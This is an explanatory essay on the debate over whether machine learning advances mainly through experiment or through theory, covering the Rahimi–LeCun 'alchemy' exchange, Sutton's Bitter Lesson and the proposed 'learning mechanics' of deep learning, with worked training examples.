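# Experiment and theory in research on machine learning and computer design

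## What the dispute is about

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts to fit data. Most other software follows rules that a person wrote. Researchers build learned systems largely by changing a model, its training or its data, measuring the result and keeping what works. Some expect this to continue, while others expect a general theory, a small set of principles from which researchers could derive the behaviour of many different systems in advance. Which view is right affects how well people can understand these systems and how far they can rely on them.

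### The exchange of December 2017

In December 2017, the main machine learning conference, NIPS (now NeurIPS), gave its "test of time" award to Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, a press account of the quarrel, he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medications. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories. Rahimi was worried because machine learning systems were entering healthcare and public debate, and he wanted society to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

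Many listeners took this as a call for more mathematics. Within days the two prizewinners corrected them in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a post on Recht's blog. By "alchemy" they meant a way of working that produces practical results, and they intended no insult. By "rigour" they meant mainly better experiments. Empiricism in the field had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or trying things until something worked. They wanted it to mean controlled experiments that explain one puzzling effect at a time, as it does in experimental physics. They asked for more effort in justification, though not for anyone to slow down, and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

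The post also gives a technical reason for concern. Practitioners adjust a model's design until the usual training method can fit it. A different method that fits the training data faster may then do worse on new data, because people chose the design to suit the usual method. The design and the training method have become dependent on each other without anyone planning it, although an engineer would like to treat them separately.

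Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the speech. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* he called the comparison insulting and wrong. Understanding is good, he wrote, but so is inventing new methods and "new tricks", and invention has almost always come first. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He explained this order by saying that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice.

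The list is persuasive but selective. Maxwell's equations came before radio, and Turing described a general-purpose computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

LeCun also argued from the history of his own field. Neural networks, the models behind most current systems, have loss functions with no guarantee that training will reach a good solution. He wrote that researchers neglected them for more than ten years for that reason and worked on methods with proofs, although neural networks performed well in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when one knows they are somewhere else. His examples of the methods researchers favored included "random feature methods", the subject of the prizewinning paper. He said that Rahimi should help to improve the state of understanding if he was unhappy with it.

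Rahimi replied the same day in *Response to Yann LeCun*, which narrowed the disagreement. He said the problem was more about teaching than theory. Experts talk about how whole models work, he argued, so the models look like magic to newcomers. He wanted experts to pass on what they knew as "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed about the teaching but, Synced reports, thought there might be no simple theorems specific to neural networks, for the same reason that no one has a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

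Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the tone suggested, though they did differ over whether simple explanations of neural networks exist. A commentator in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) thought that LeCun had partly argued against points Rahimi never made. On the street light, Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* reasonably sided with LeCun where the aim is a working system, but argued that a person who wants to understand the terrain does well to begin where it is lit and work outwards. The word "alchemy" has remained in use. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, titled a 2024 keynote *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

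### How people train a learned system

A programmer can filter unwanted e-mail by writing rules, such as one that rejects any message containing a certain phrase. To build a learned filter instead, the programmer collects messages that people have already sorted and runs a training procedure to find parameters that reproduce the sorting. The programmer can see why the first filter rejected a message by reading its rules, but the learned filter contains numbers, possibly billions of them, with no written reason for any rejection.

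Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what a training run needs. There is an architecture, a formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output by means of parameters θ. There is a dataset of inputs, each with its desired output. There is a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. And there is an update rule, which changes the parameters so as to reduce the loss:

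new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the loss at old θ)

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. The model multiplies its input by θ, and the dataset holds one example, in which input 2 should give output 6, so the right value of θ is 3. Training starts at θ = 1, where the output is 2, the error is 4 and the loss, which here is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16. With η at 0.05, the rule moves θ to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step moves θ to 2.28 and the loss drops to about 2.07. With η at 0.3, the first step overshoots to 5.8, the loss rises to 31.36, and it keeps rising with each further step.

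The number η is the learning rate. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training begins, like the number of layers in a network and their width. In the toy case, a line of algebra shows that every learning rate above 0.25 will fail. No comparably simple calculation covers the whole of a large network, and people mostly find good settings by trying them. François Chollet, then at Google, complained that researchers choose learning rates by "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in a *Science* article, cited by MindBlog, 2018).

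A current example is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The team ran most of its design experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0005. The training data was 70% educational web pages, 20% computer code and 10% mathematics. One such run took about a day and a half on eight graphics processors.

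The team could not tell from the loss alone which version was better. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word is easier to predict, but this does not make the model more capable. Researchers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. The playbook's list includes MMLU, about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, and HumanEval, 164 small programming problems. Benchmarks have also influenced the direction of research. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the field's concentration on ever larger models to a change in what researchers counted as scientific progress, which began in the 1980s.

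Researchers find out what a component contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove or change that component, keep everything else the same, and train again. Rahimi recommended such studies in 2018. They are now routine at Hugging Face, where the team ran more than 100 of them for SmolLM3. Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 hours of processor time, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

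Even at that price, nobody can test everything, because the components interact and there are too many combinations. Someone has to decide which experiment to run next, and "intuition" here means practised judgement in making that decision. It differs from the ability to guess results by reasoning, which the playbook cautions against trusting. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, although one would expect them to be excellent training material. A researcher with good intuition may be wrong about the outcome and still have picked a comparison worth running. Rahimi said he had the deepest respect for people who build such intuitions quickly, but complained that the rest of the field could not learn them.

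### Five meanings of "theory"

Part of the confusion in 2017 came from the word "theory", which covers at least five different things in this field.

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that some quantity will stay within a stated limit whenever certain conditions hold, either always or with high probability. The prizewinners, Rahimi and Recht, had proved one themselves in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008). They studied networks whose inner functions are chosen at random, so that training sets only the weights that combine them. They proved a limit on such a network's error on new examples, given the size of the dataset and the number of random functions. Such a guarantee protects against bad luck, but it may be little help in understanding the ordinary case. Simon and colleagues note that neural networks learn and generalise better than the classical guarantees can explain.

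One can instead try to calculate what will usually happen. In the toy example above, with a learning rate of 0.05, the loss after t steps is 16 × 0.36ᵗ, which can be calculated before training. Researchers can make similar calculations for deep linear networks, which have many layers but lack the non-linear operations that let ordinary networks represent a wider range of functions. Simon and colleagues want a general theory built from such quantitative predictions of typical behaviour, and they value accuracy in the average case more than rigorous limits on the worst case.

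An empirical law is a regularity that people find by measurement and can use for prediction, whether or not anyone can derive it from theory. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and engineers could use it long before physicists derived it from the motion of molecules. The best-known counterparts in machine learning are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it.

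An account of a mechanism explains how the parts of one particular system produce one behaviour. One example concerns a training run that Rahimi described in the alchemy speech. The run broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and he cited it as evidence that the standard training methods were unstable. A colleague then found the cause. Adam, a popular version of the update rule, has a setting that is normally 0.999, and the new rounding turned it into 1. Adam divides by a quantity that depends on how far this setting is below 1, so it was now dividing by zero. The explanation is complete and anyone can check it, but it covers a single bug. The prizewinners accepted it and said their other examples of instability still stood. Interpretability research looks for mechanisms inside trained models, where they are much harder to find.

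Finally, teams rely on rules of thumb. Most raise the learning rate gradually during a "warm-up" period at the start of training. In the playbook's comparison of eight language models, six used a warm-up of 2,000 steps, though the models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. New projects usually start from the settings of an earlier successful project, so a number like this can spread without anyone showing that it is the best choice.

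LeCun warned against attachment to theory and gave the demand for guarantees as his example. Rahimi and Recht were asking mostly for explanations of mechanisms, which they expected to come from small controlled experiments. A person can want explanations of mechanisms without being interested in guarantees, and vice versa.

Experimental work still depends on theory in a looser sense. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that every inference from data must start from some conceptual assumptions. In the playbook, for example, choosing nine benchmarks as the measure of a good model already requires a view of what a good model is.

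### Three questions that people run together

There is little disagreement about how researchers work now. Simon and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic about theory, say that it plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning. Hugging Face calls machine learning "very much an experimental science". The open question about current practice is why it succeeds so well. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, credits open data, code that anyone can run again and competitive testing, and complains that few people study why this combination works. He also notes that outsiders can learn only so much from a model whose developer publishes the parameters but keeps the training data private. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the learning process is hidden, which is true for whoever runs the training but not for these outsiders.

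The dispute is about how researchers will work in future. Some expect experiment to stay in the lead, with theory explaining the results afterward. Simon and colleagues expect a general theory that resembles physics. Others expect something closer to molecular and cell biology, with detailed knowledge of many particular mechanisms and few universal equations. The historical record does not settle the dispute, because people on different sides cite the same cases. LeCun used the steam engine and the airplane to defend building without theory. Simon and colleagues use them to argue that a theory is on its way, and add that aerodynamics made for better aircraft.

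How researchers should work depends on what one wants from the field and which mistakes one fears most. LeCun feared that a demand for theory would lead people to drop good methods, as he believed it had before. Rahimi feared that hospitals and elections would come to depend on systems whose makers could not explain them. Neither fear depends on whether trial and error will go on producing the best systems. Someone may expect it to and still want more money and talent to go into explaining those systems. Simon and colleagues give regulation as another reason to seek explanations. They write that some regulation of AI is likely, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

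## The case for putting experiment first

When LeCun defended invention without theory in 2017, he argued from history. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the same history favours theory, yet he leans towards the experimenters. In a September 2022 note on the role of explanation in AI, now part of his online notebook *Sporadica* (2024), he writes that new technologies often begin with tinkering, but better explanations then make further progress possible. A person can build a sundial with a hazy idea of the solar system, while an atomic clock requires a deep understanding of many phenomena. Nielsen suspects that machine learning may be an exception to this pattern.

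### Cheap trials

His reason is the time a trial takes. Anyone with a new clock design used to have to build and test it, which could take months or years. A clockmaker could therefore try only a few designs and needed explanations to tell which ones were worth building.

Machine learning researchers can search differently. According to Nielsen, they start with a general architecture, let a computer try trillions of possibilities guided by a simple rule, and rely on being able to recognise progress. His example is gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of the loss described above. He imagines a machine that could do the same for clocks, building trillions of them and making tiny improvements to those that kept better time. People would complain that the new clockmakers did not understand what they were doing, but the clocks would become more accurate than any before.

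Nielsen's argument covers two searches that take very different amounts of compute per trial. Inside a training run, the computer looks for good parameters, and each step takes very little compute. Nobody has a theory for setting a billion parameters by hand, or needs one. Outside the run, people look for a good architecture, dataset and hyperparameters, and each trial is a whole training run. Hugging Face made a little over 100 such trials for SmolLM3, far fewer than trillions. The argument is very strong for the search inside the run, but its strength for the search outside depends on how much compute each run takes.

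Nielsen expects critics to reply that this kind of search will get stuck at crucial points where only understanding helps. He answers that critics who say this no longer claim that progress requires understanding in principle, and are only predicting particular obstacles. He adds that they do not seem to be the people who build better systems. The first answer is fair, but the second is weaker, because someone can be right about an obstacle without having built anything. Rahimi and Recht had also won a prize for their methods when they complained about alchemy.

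In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, Nielsen gives more weight to obstacles. He says scientists get stuck where the methods that worked before do not apply and there is no "crank you can turn". His programmer friends can now build in three hours a prototype that used to take three weeks, but they are short of good design ideas instead. Faster trials may therefore shift the difficulty from testing designs to thinking of ones worth testing.

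### What a theory is worth

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much the price of a trial matters. Suppose that a team has N candidate designs, that testing one costs c, and that a theory can rule out a fraction f of them in advance. Testing every design costs N × c. With the theory, the team tests only (1 − f) × N designs, so it saves

f × N × c

The theory is worth at most what the team would spend on extra tests without it. If there are 1,000 designs and the theory rules out 90% of them, that is the cost of 900 tests.

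| Assumed cost of one trial | Testing all 1,000 designs | Testing the remaining 100 | Most that the theory can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| $10,000 | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| $10 million | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

When a trial costs one dollar and a researcher costs $100 an hour, running the tests is cheaper than looking for a theory, because the researcher would have to find the theory within nine hours to save money.

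If each trial is instead a large training run that costs $10 million, the formula gives $9 billion, but no team would pay for 1,000 such runs. A team with $100 million can afford ten. If it picks them at random, it has a 1% chance of including the best design. The theory raises this to 10%, as long as it has not wrongly ruled out the best design. The upper limit no longer applies, because the team cannot afford to replace the theory with more tests. The theory's value now depends on how much better the best design is than the one the team would otherwise have used.

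The formula counts only one search, so it may understate the value of general theory. If the same theory helped in 10,000 separate one-dollar searches of this kind, it could save $9 million. But the formula also assumes that the theory is right. A wrong theory can rule out the best design before anyone tests it, a mistake that a team testing everything cannot make. LeCun believes that something like this happened when researchers avoided neural networks because the networks came without guarantees.

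A cheap trial also has to measure the right thing. The blog Nintil quotes a warning by Scannell and colleagues (2022) about the search for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against isolated biological targets, usually proteins, and found less. The later tests were fast and cheap, but they predicted less well whether a compound would work as a medicine. Machine learning has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model.

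Good measurements can be expensive even when running trials is not. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 180,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over several decades. Nielsen estimates that obtaining them cost several billion dollars and calls the AI only a small part of the story. Once those structures existed, a computer could check a predicted shape at almost no cost. In fields where nobody has paid for such data, researchers have nothing to check their inexpensive trials against.

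### Expert knowledge and computation

Nielsen explains why people might be able to do without explanations. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, claims in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI shows something similar. His short essay has become a standard reference for the view that general methods and more computation work best.

Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if they will always have the computers they have now, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first. But much more computation soon becomes available, and the built-in knowledge makes the program harder to combine with methods that could use the extra computation. Progress levels off, and a breakthrough then comes from researchers who relied on search and learning,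 the two methods that he thinks can use almost any amount of computation.

Sutton's cases come from four fields. In chess, a program that searched very deeply beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the disappointment of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, and that people should build in only methods that let a system discover those contents itself.

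Nielsen objected to this history in an undated reply, which he calls rough notes by a non-expert. The chess program, IBM's Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One rule raised the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers described that rule as critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, did learn chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton, but Nielsen guesses that its method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Sutton says that general methods "ultimately" win, and Nielsen points out that this could mean a team waits five years or a hundred.

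He also lists cases where knowledge still helps. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that standard deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems in particle physics until researchers build in the known symmetries, the changes that leave the physics the same. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that Sutton's lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. This fits Sutton's own account of vision, in which he says that modern networks keep a few assumptions such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Convolution builds in people's knowledge that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture.

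Ten years before Sutton's essay, three researchers at Google made a related case about language. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) takes its title from an article by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who asked why simple formulas explain so much of physics. The three researchers thought that problems involving people were different. According to their abstract, nobody had solved such problems with a neat formula like F = ma, Newton's law of force and acceleration, and it was better to accept the complexity and learn from the large amounts of noisy, unlabelled data that people produce anyway. One lesson they drew from speech recognition and machine translation was that memorising examples is a good policy when there are a lot of them. On Google's research blog, Pereira wrote that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were "to author extremely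 elegant theories".

Large language models have since borne this out for language. But Sutton and the three Google researchers were arguing against theories of particular subjects, such as chess or grammar. Someone could accept everything they wrote and still expect a general theory of learning, which would explain why the same training method works on both. Sutton's argument makes that expectation more reasonable in one respect, because a theorist has fewer things to explain if a few general methods produce most of the results.

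Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, makes a much stronger claim than the case for experiment requires. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he predicts that there will be no traditional, mathematical "general science" of machine learning, and probably none of neuroscience either. He compares training to adaptive evolution in biology and expects an account closer to his own work on simple computer programs. Nielsen's argument would hold even if a general theory existed, provided that finding it took more effort than it saved.

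### Shared data, code and challenges

Experiments that are easy to run lead to faster progress when many people can build on each other's results. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho describes researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can run, and setting common challenges in which everyone works on the same task and receives a score. When all this takes almost no effort, Donoho calls it "frictionless reproducibility". A newcomer can download last month's best system, change one thing, and find out within hours or days whether the score improves.

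Donoho also considers what happens when one part is missing. If researchers share data and code but have no challenge, others can check a result but have no agreed way to tell whether a change is an improvement. If they have data and a challenge but no shared code, everyone can see who won, but they cannot build on the winner's method. He credits the full combination with drawing researchers into "a tight loop of iterative experimental modification and improvement". The combination reduces the effort each trial takes and gives researchers a way to recognise progress. Nielsen's argument depends on both, and neither requires anyone to explain why a change worked.

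*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) repeats Donoho's judgement that machine learning has gone furthest in this direction and contrasts it with psychology, citing a large replication study in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses reproduced. The contrast does not prove that sharing caused machine learning's faster progress, since experiments on software are also much easier to repeat than experiments on people. Still, sharing is a plausible part of the answer to Recht's question of why the field's way of working succeeds.

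A 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, illustrates the attitude of putting experiment first. It compared several versions of one of the transformer's layers. In the standard layer, a fixed function determines how much of each number to pass on. In Shazeer's versions, the layer computes a second set of numbers and multiplies the first set by them, so that training determines what gets through. He adjusted the layer's size to keep the number of parameters about the same, and several of his versions did better than the standard one. He offered no explanation and, in a well-known joke, credited their success to divine benevolence.

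Other developers could use the result without waiting for an explanation, and Meta's Llama models adopted one of the versions. The comparison was also roughly the kind of controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for. But it came with no account of when the improvement would stop, so a developer with a very different network would have to run the comparison again.

### LeCun in 2026

LeCun still has confidence in invention, but he does not think more computation and more trials will be enough. He now chairs his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and set out his views in an interview with James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

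He also extends the case for experiment there to the rest of science. A learned system can predict what a complicated physical system will do without explaining it, and much faster than a calculation from basic laws. He mentions a pile of sand, for which the theory is still unclear, and two sheets of carbon that become superconducting when one sits at an angle of 1.1 degrees to the other. He says nobody can usefully derive such behaviour from a few equations, but a system trained on data might predict it.

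LeCun disagrees with Sutton about what AI itself needs. He says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still missing, whereas many people in the field think they have the right approach and only need to scale it up. His example is from astronomy. People could predict the positions of the planets for centuries, but the apparent backward motion of some planets became easy to understand only after astronomers put the Sun at the centre. He wants learned systems to find such simplifications themselves. In JEPA, the design he favours, a network learns a summary of its input that leaves out unpredictable details, and makes predictions about that summary instead of, for example, every pixel of a video.

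So a concept guides LeCun's search, much as explanations guided the clockmakers, but he has not derived it from a general theory and still expects experiment to decide whether it is right. He insists that researchers publish their ideas so that others can test them, because people who work in secret fool themselves, and he credits shared code with much of the field's speed. His view that scaling will fall short is a forecast, and he has a company that depends on whether it is correct.

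### The price of the largest runs

An obvious weakness in Nielsen's argument is that the largest training runs are expensive. When he replied to Sutton, only a few organisations would pay more than a few thousand dollars to train a network, and he thought many might one day pay millions. If a single run costs millions, its developers, like the clockmaker, can afford few attempts, and by Nielsen's own reasoning they need some way to choose which design to build.

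Defenders of experiment reply that small trials can guide large ones. Hugging Face used this approach for SmolLM3, and a single test run took about a thousandth of the processor time of the main training run.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate designs, and a training run costs $10 million at full size but $10,000 at small scale. The team could test every design at small scale for $10 million, then spend another $10 million on a full-sized run of the winner, without needing a theory of why that design won. The total would be $20 million, compared with $10 billion for testing every design at full size.

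But this approach would work only if the small trials ranked the designs in roughly the right order. If results at small size were unrelated to results at full size, the team would have spent $10 million to do no better than choosing at random. A team that found that training on scientific papers harmed its small models, for instance, could not tell from those trials whether large models would suffer too. Some problems, such as unstable runs, may appear only at full size.

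Researchers therefore have to test the claim made in this reply, and they can do so without any theory. They can rank a set of designs in small trials, train the same designs at full size, and compare the two rankings. They have to include the designs that lost the small trials to find out whether any of them would win at full size. This means paying for several large runs of designs that look unlikely to win, an expense that small trials are supposed to avoid.

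## The case that a general theory is coming

If theorists could calculate how a design will behave at full size, researchers could rule out unpromising designs without training them. Adriano Barra, a theoretical physicist at the University of Salento, told Karen Emslie of Communications of the ACM that trial and error is grossly inefficient, and that a theory of how to design and train networks would probably save a lot of electricity. He added that the field has "a million learning rules, but no mathematical theory that explains them all".

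In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a general theory, which they call learning mechanics, is now emerging. They do not claim that it is finished. They admit that theory plays little part in daily practice and write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", a complaint Rahimi made in 2017.

The paper came out of a week-long retreat paid for by Imbue, an AI company. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview with the two lead authors, Kunin says that the paper's five lines of evidence are the ones the group found most promising but do not cover the whole field. A critical blog post, *Quick Paper Review*, fairly calls the paper a manifesto, though many of the paper's claims are specific enough to check.

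### What a mechanics of learning would cover

Mechanics is the part of physics that deals with forces and motion. Simon and colleagues borrow the word because training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each parameter. The slope of the loss acts as the force, and training ends near a low point, much as a ball comes to rest in a valley. In the Imbue interview, Kunin gives a practical reason to study this motion. Engineers design a bridge directly, but people who build a learned system choose the architecture, data and hyperparameters, and training then produces the system. To predict the result from those choices, they would need a theory of training.

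The theory would give numerical predictions, derived from the update rule, with clear limits on where they apply. Simon and colleagues hope that it will greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning and help people design datasets. They expect learning mechanics to deal with totals and averages, such as the loss, rather than follow every parameter, just as physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

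The paper offers five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks become easier to describe in limits such as infinite width. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, such as scaling laws. Theorists have learned to separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. Finally, networks built and trained in different ways often turn out to be alike. The paper gives precedents from physics for each kind. For instance, physicists can solve the hydrogen atom, and Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by measurement before anyone could derive them.

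Large AI companies measure relationships between hyperparameters when they scale up their models, and in the interview Simon also counts these relationships as an early form of theory. But they are empirical laws, and the forecast in the paper's title is harder to fulfil, and more interesting, if it refers to a general theory from which researchers could have derived them.

### Solving a small network

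The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network. It has no non-linear operations, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs however many layers it has, and a one-layer network could represent the same function. Theorists study it because, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, hidden layers still change how it learns.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out what the change is. In the smallest version, an input passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the network multiplies it by a × b. Suppose that the right answer is to multiply by s. Training then has to bring the product u = a × b up to s. The update to a is proportional to b, and the update to b is proportional to a, so two small weights hold each other back. If the weights start out equal, the product changes at the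 rate

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate and t counts passes through the data. Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from a value u₀, the product reaches half its final value at

t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − u₀) / u₀)

A larger network learns many such relationships at once. Saxe and colleagues used a standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, to split the data into patterns, each with its own strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

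If two patterns with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final value at about 1.04τ and the weaker one at about 3.45τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, those times are about 1,040 and 3,450 passes through the data.

| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4), share learned | Weak pattern (s = 1), share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 1% | under 1% |
| 1τ | 43% | under 1% |
| 2τ | over 99% | 5% |
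| 3τ | over 99% | 29% |
| 4τ | over 99% | 75% |
| 5τ | over 99% | 96% |

The loss falls, stays almost level for a while and then falls again. This does not happen with a single layer, where one weight w follows τ dw/dt = s − w and gets halfway to s after about 0.69τ, however strong the pattern is.

The exact solution assumes that the network is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat the steps as continuous motion. It also assumes that the starting weights are aligned with the patterns, so that the patterns do not interfere with each other, and are equally large in both layers. The conditions on the starting weights matter least in practice, because simulations that began from small random weights stayed close to the solution.

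Saxe and colleagues also trained a non-linear network on data that imitated a family tree, with 32 items and 1,000 features for each. The network learned the patterns roughly as they had calculated, though they warned that this probably depended on the problem. Psychologists had long used non-linear networks to model how infants form concepts. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that later work found many of the same effects in linear networks, which also learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Linear networks can help to explain the order in which networks learn, but not how they become capable, because a linear network would still do badly at most real tasks.

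The same small network also has a conservation law, like those in physics. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output the same. A theorem by the mathematician Emmy Noether connects such symmetries to quantities that never change, here a² − b². Theorists later found similar quantities in ordinary non-linear networks. Simon and colleagues report that real training, which moves in noisy steps, disturbs these quantities only weakly and predictably.

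### The edge of stability

In the earlier example with one parameter, every learning rate above 0.25 failed. The reason applies much more widely. Near a low point, a smooth loss has roughly the shape of a bowl, ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope at x is hx, so one step of training gives

new x = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

If ηh is between 0 and 2, the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1 and the distance shrinks. If ηh is more than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away on the other side. Training in a bowl is therefore unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η. In the earlier example the curvature was 8, so the limit on η is 0.25. At η = 0.3 the factor is −1.4, so the first step took the parameter from 2 below the right value to 2.8 above it.

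A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable at a given learning rate. A learning rate low enough to be stable at first may not stay within the limit, because the sharpness changes during training. Simon and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which one of them, Jeremy Cohen, and others trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using the whole dataset for every step. The sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there or just above. A learning rate of 0.01 would lead to a sharpness of about 200, and 0.02 to about 100.

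The bowl calculation gives the right number here, but it also predicts that training will break down, and training carried on. Damian and others later explained why. The curvature of a real loss varies from place to place, like a valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other. When the parameters bounce between the walls, the bouncing raises the loss more at the narrow end, so the update rule pushes them, on average, towards the wide end, where the curvature is lower. The bouncing then dies down, and the sharpness can start to rise again.

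This is probably the best example of what the fourteen researchers have in mind. People measured a regularity, derived much of it from the update rule, and then closely predicted the path of training in realistic networks. But nobody can still explain quantitatively why the sharpness of a realistic network rises. The account is also most complete for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas people train language models on small batches of examples, usually with Adam or a similar update rule.

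It is also unclear how sharpness relates to a model's quality. A popular idea is that models in flatter regions of the loss landscape do better on new examples. A researcher writing in *Thoughts on learning mechanics* has always been suspicious of this idea and guesses that flatness is a proxy for some more basic property.

A simpler rule applies to small batches. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps keeps training on nearly the same path. Practitioners used this as a rule of thumb before theorists derived it by treating the noisy steps as continuous random motion. The same reasoning led to a different rule for optimizers like Adam, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch calls for a learning rate only about 1.4 times as high.

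### Infinitely wide networks

Nobody can write a useful equation for each of several billion parameters. Physicists had the same problem with the molecules in a gas. They derived the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, by assuming an infinite number of molecules, and it works well for the finite number in a real container. Machine learning theorists similarly let the number of units in each layer of a network grow without limit.

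How much each unit changes during training depends on how much the network scales down that unit's contribution to the output. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and training has to change the output by 1, with each unit contributing equally to the change. If the network multiplies each contribution by 0.01 (one over the square root of the width), each unit only has to change by 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If it multiplies each contribution by 0.0001 (one over the width), each unit has to change by 1. As the network gets wider, the change in each unit shrinks towards zero under the first scaling and stays the same size under the second.

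The choice of scaling has a large effect on what the network learns. A feature is what an internal unit responds to, such as an edge in a photograph. Under the first scaling, the features stay almost as they were at the random start, and the network in effect only learns how to combine them. Researchers call this "lazy" training. Rahimi and Recht's 2008 networks, with their random inner functions, worked in a similar way. Under the second scaling, training is "rich", and the features change to suit the data.

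Lazy networks are much easier to analyse. Because the slopes hardly change during training, theorists can calculate from the starting weights how a training step on one example will alter the answer to any other. They call the resulting table of numbers the neural tangent kernel, and can use it to accurately predict a lazy network's average error on new examples. But ordinary networks often need fewer examples than these calculations imply, because they learn features. Simon and colleagues therefore suggest that the lazy limit is the wrong one to study, although they cite recent evidence that fine-tuning (further training a finished language model on new data) comes close to it.

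The difference also shows up at ordinary widths. In an experiment that the paper reproduces, the experimenters trained a network with 200 units to imitate one with three, changing only the scale of its output between runs. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the network's weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell.

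Many theorists believe that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, just as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. They admit that nobody has proved it or stated it precisely, but they say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if people could not get that benefit any other way. The rich limit has produced rules for carrying learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones, which supports the hypothesis for width.

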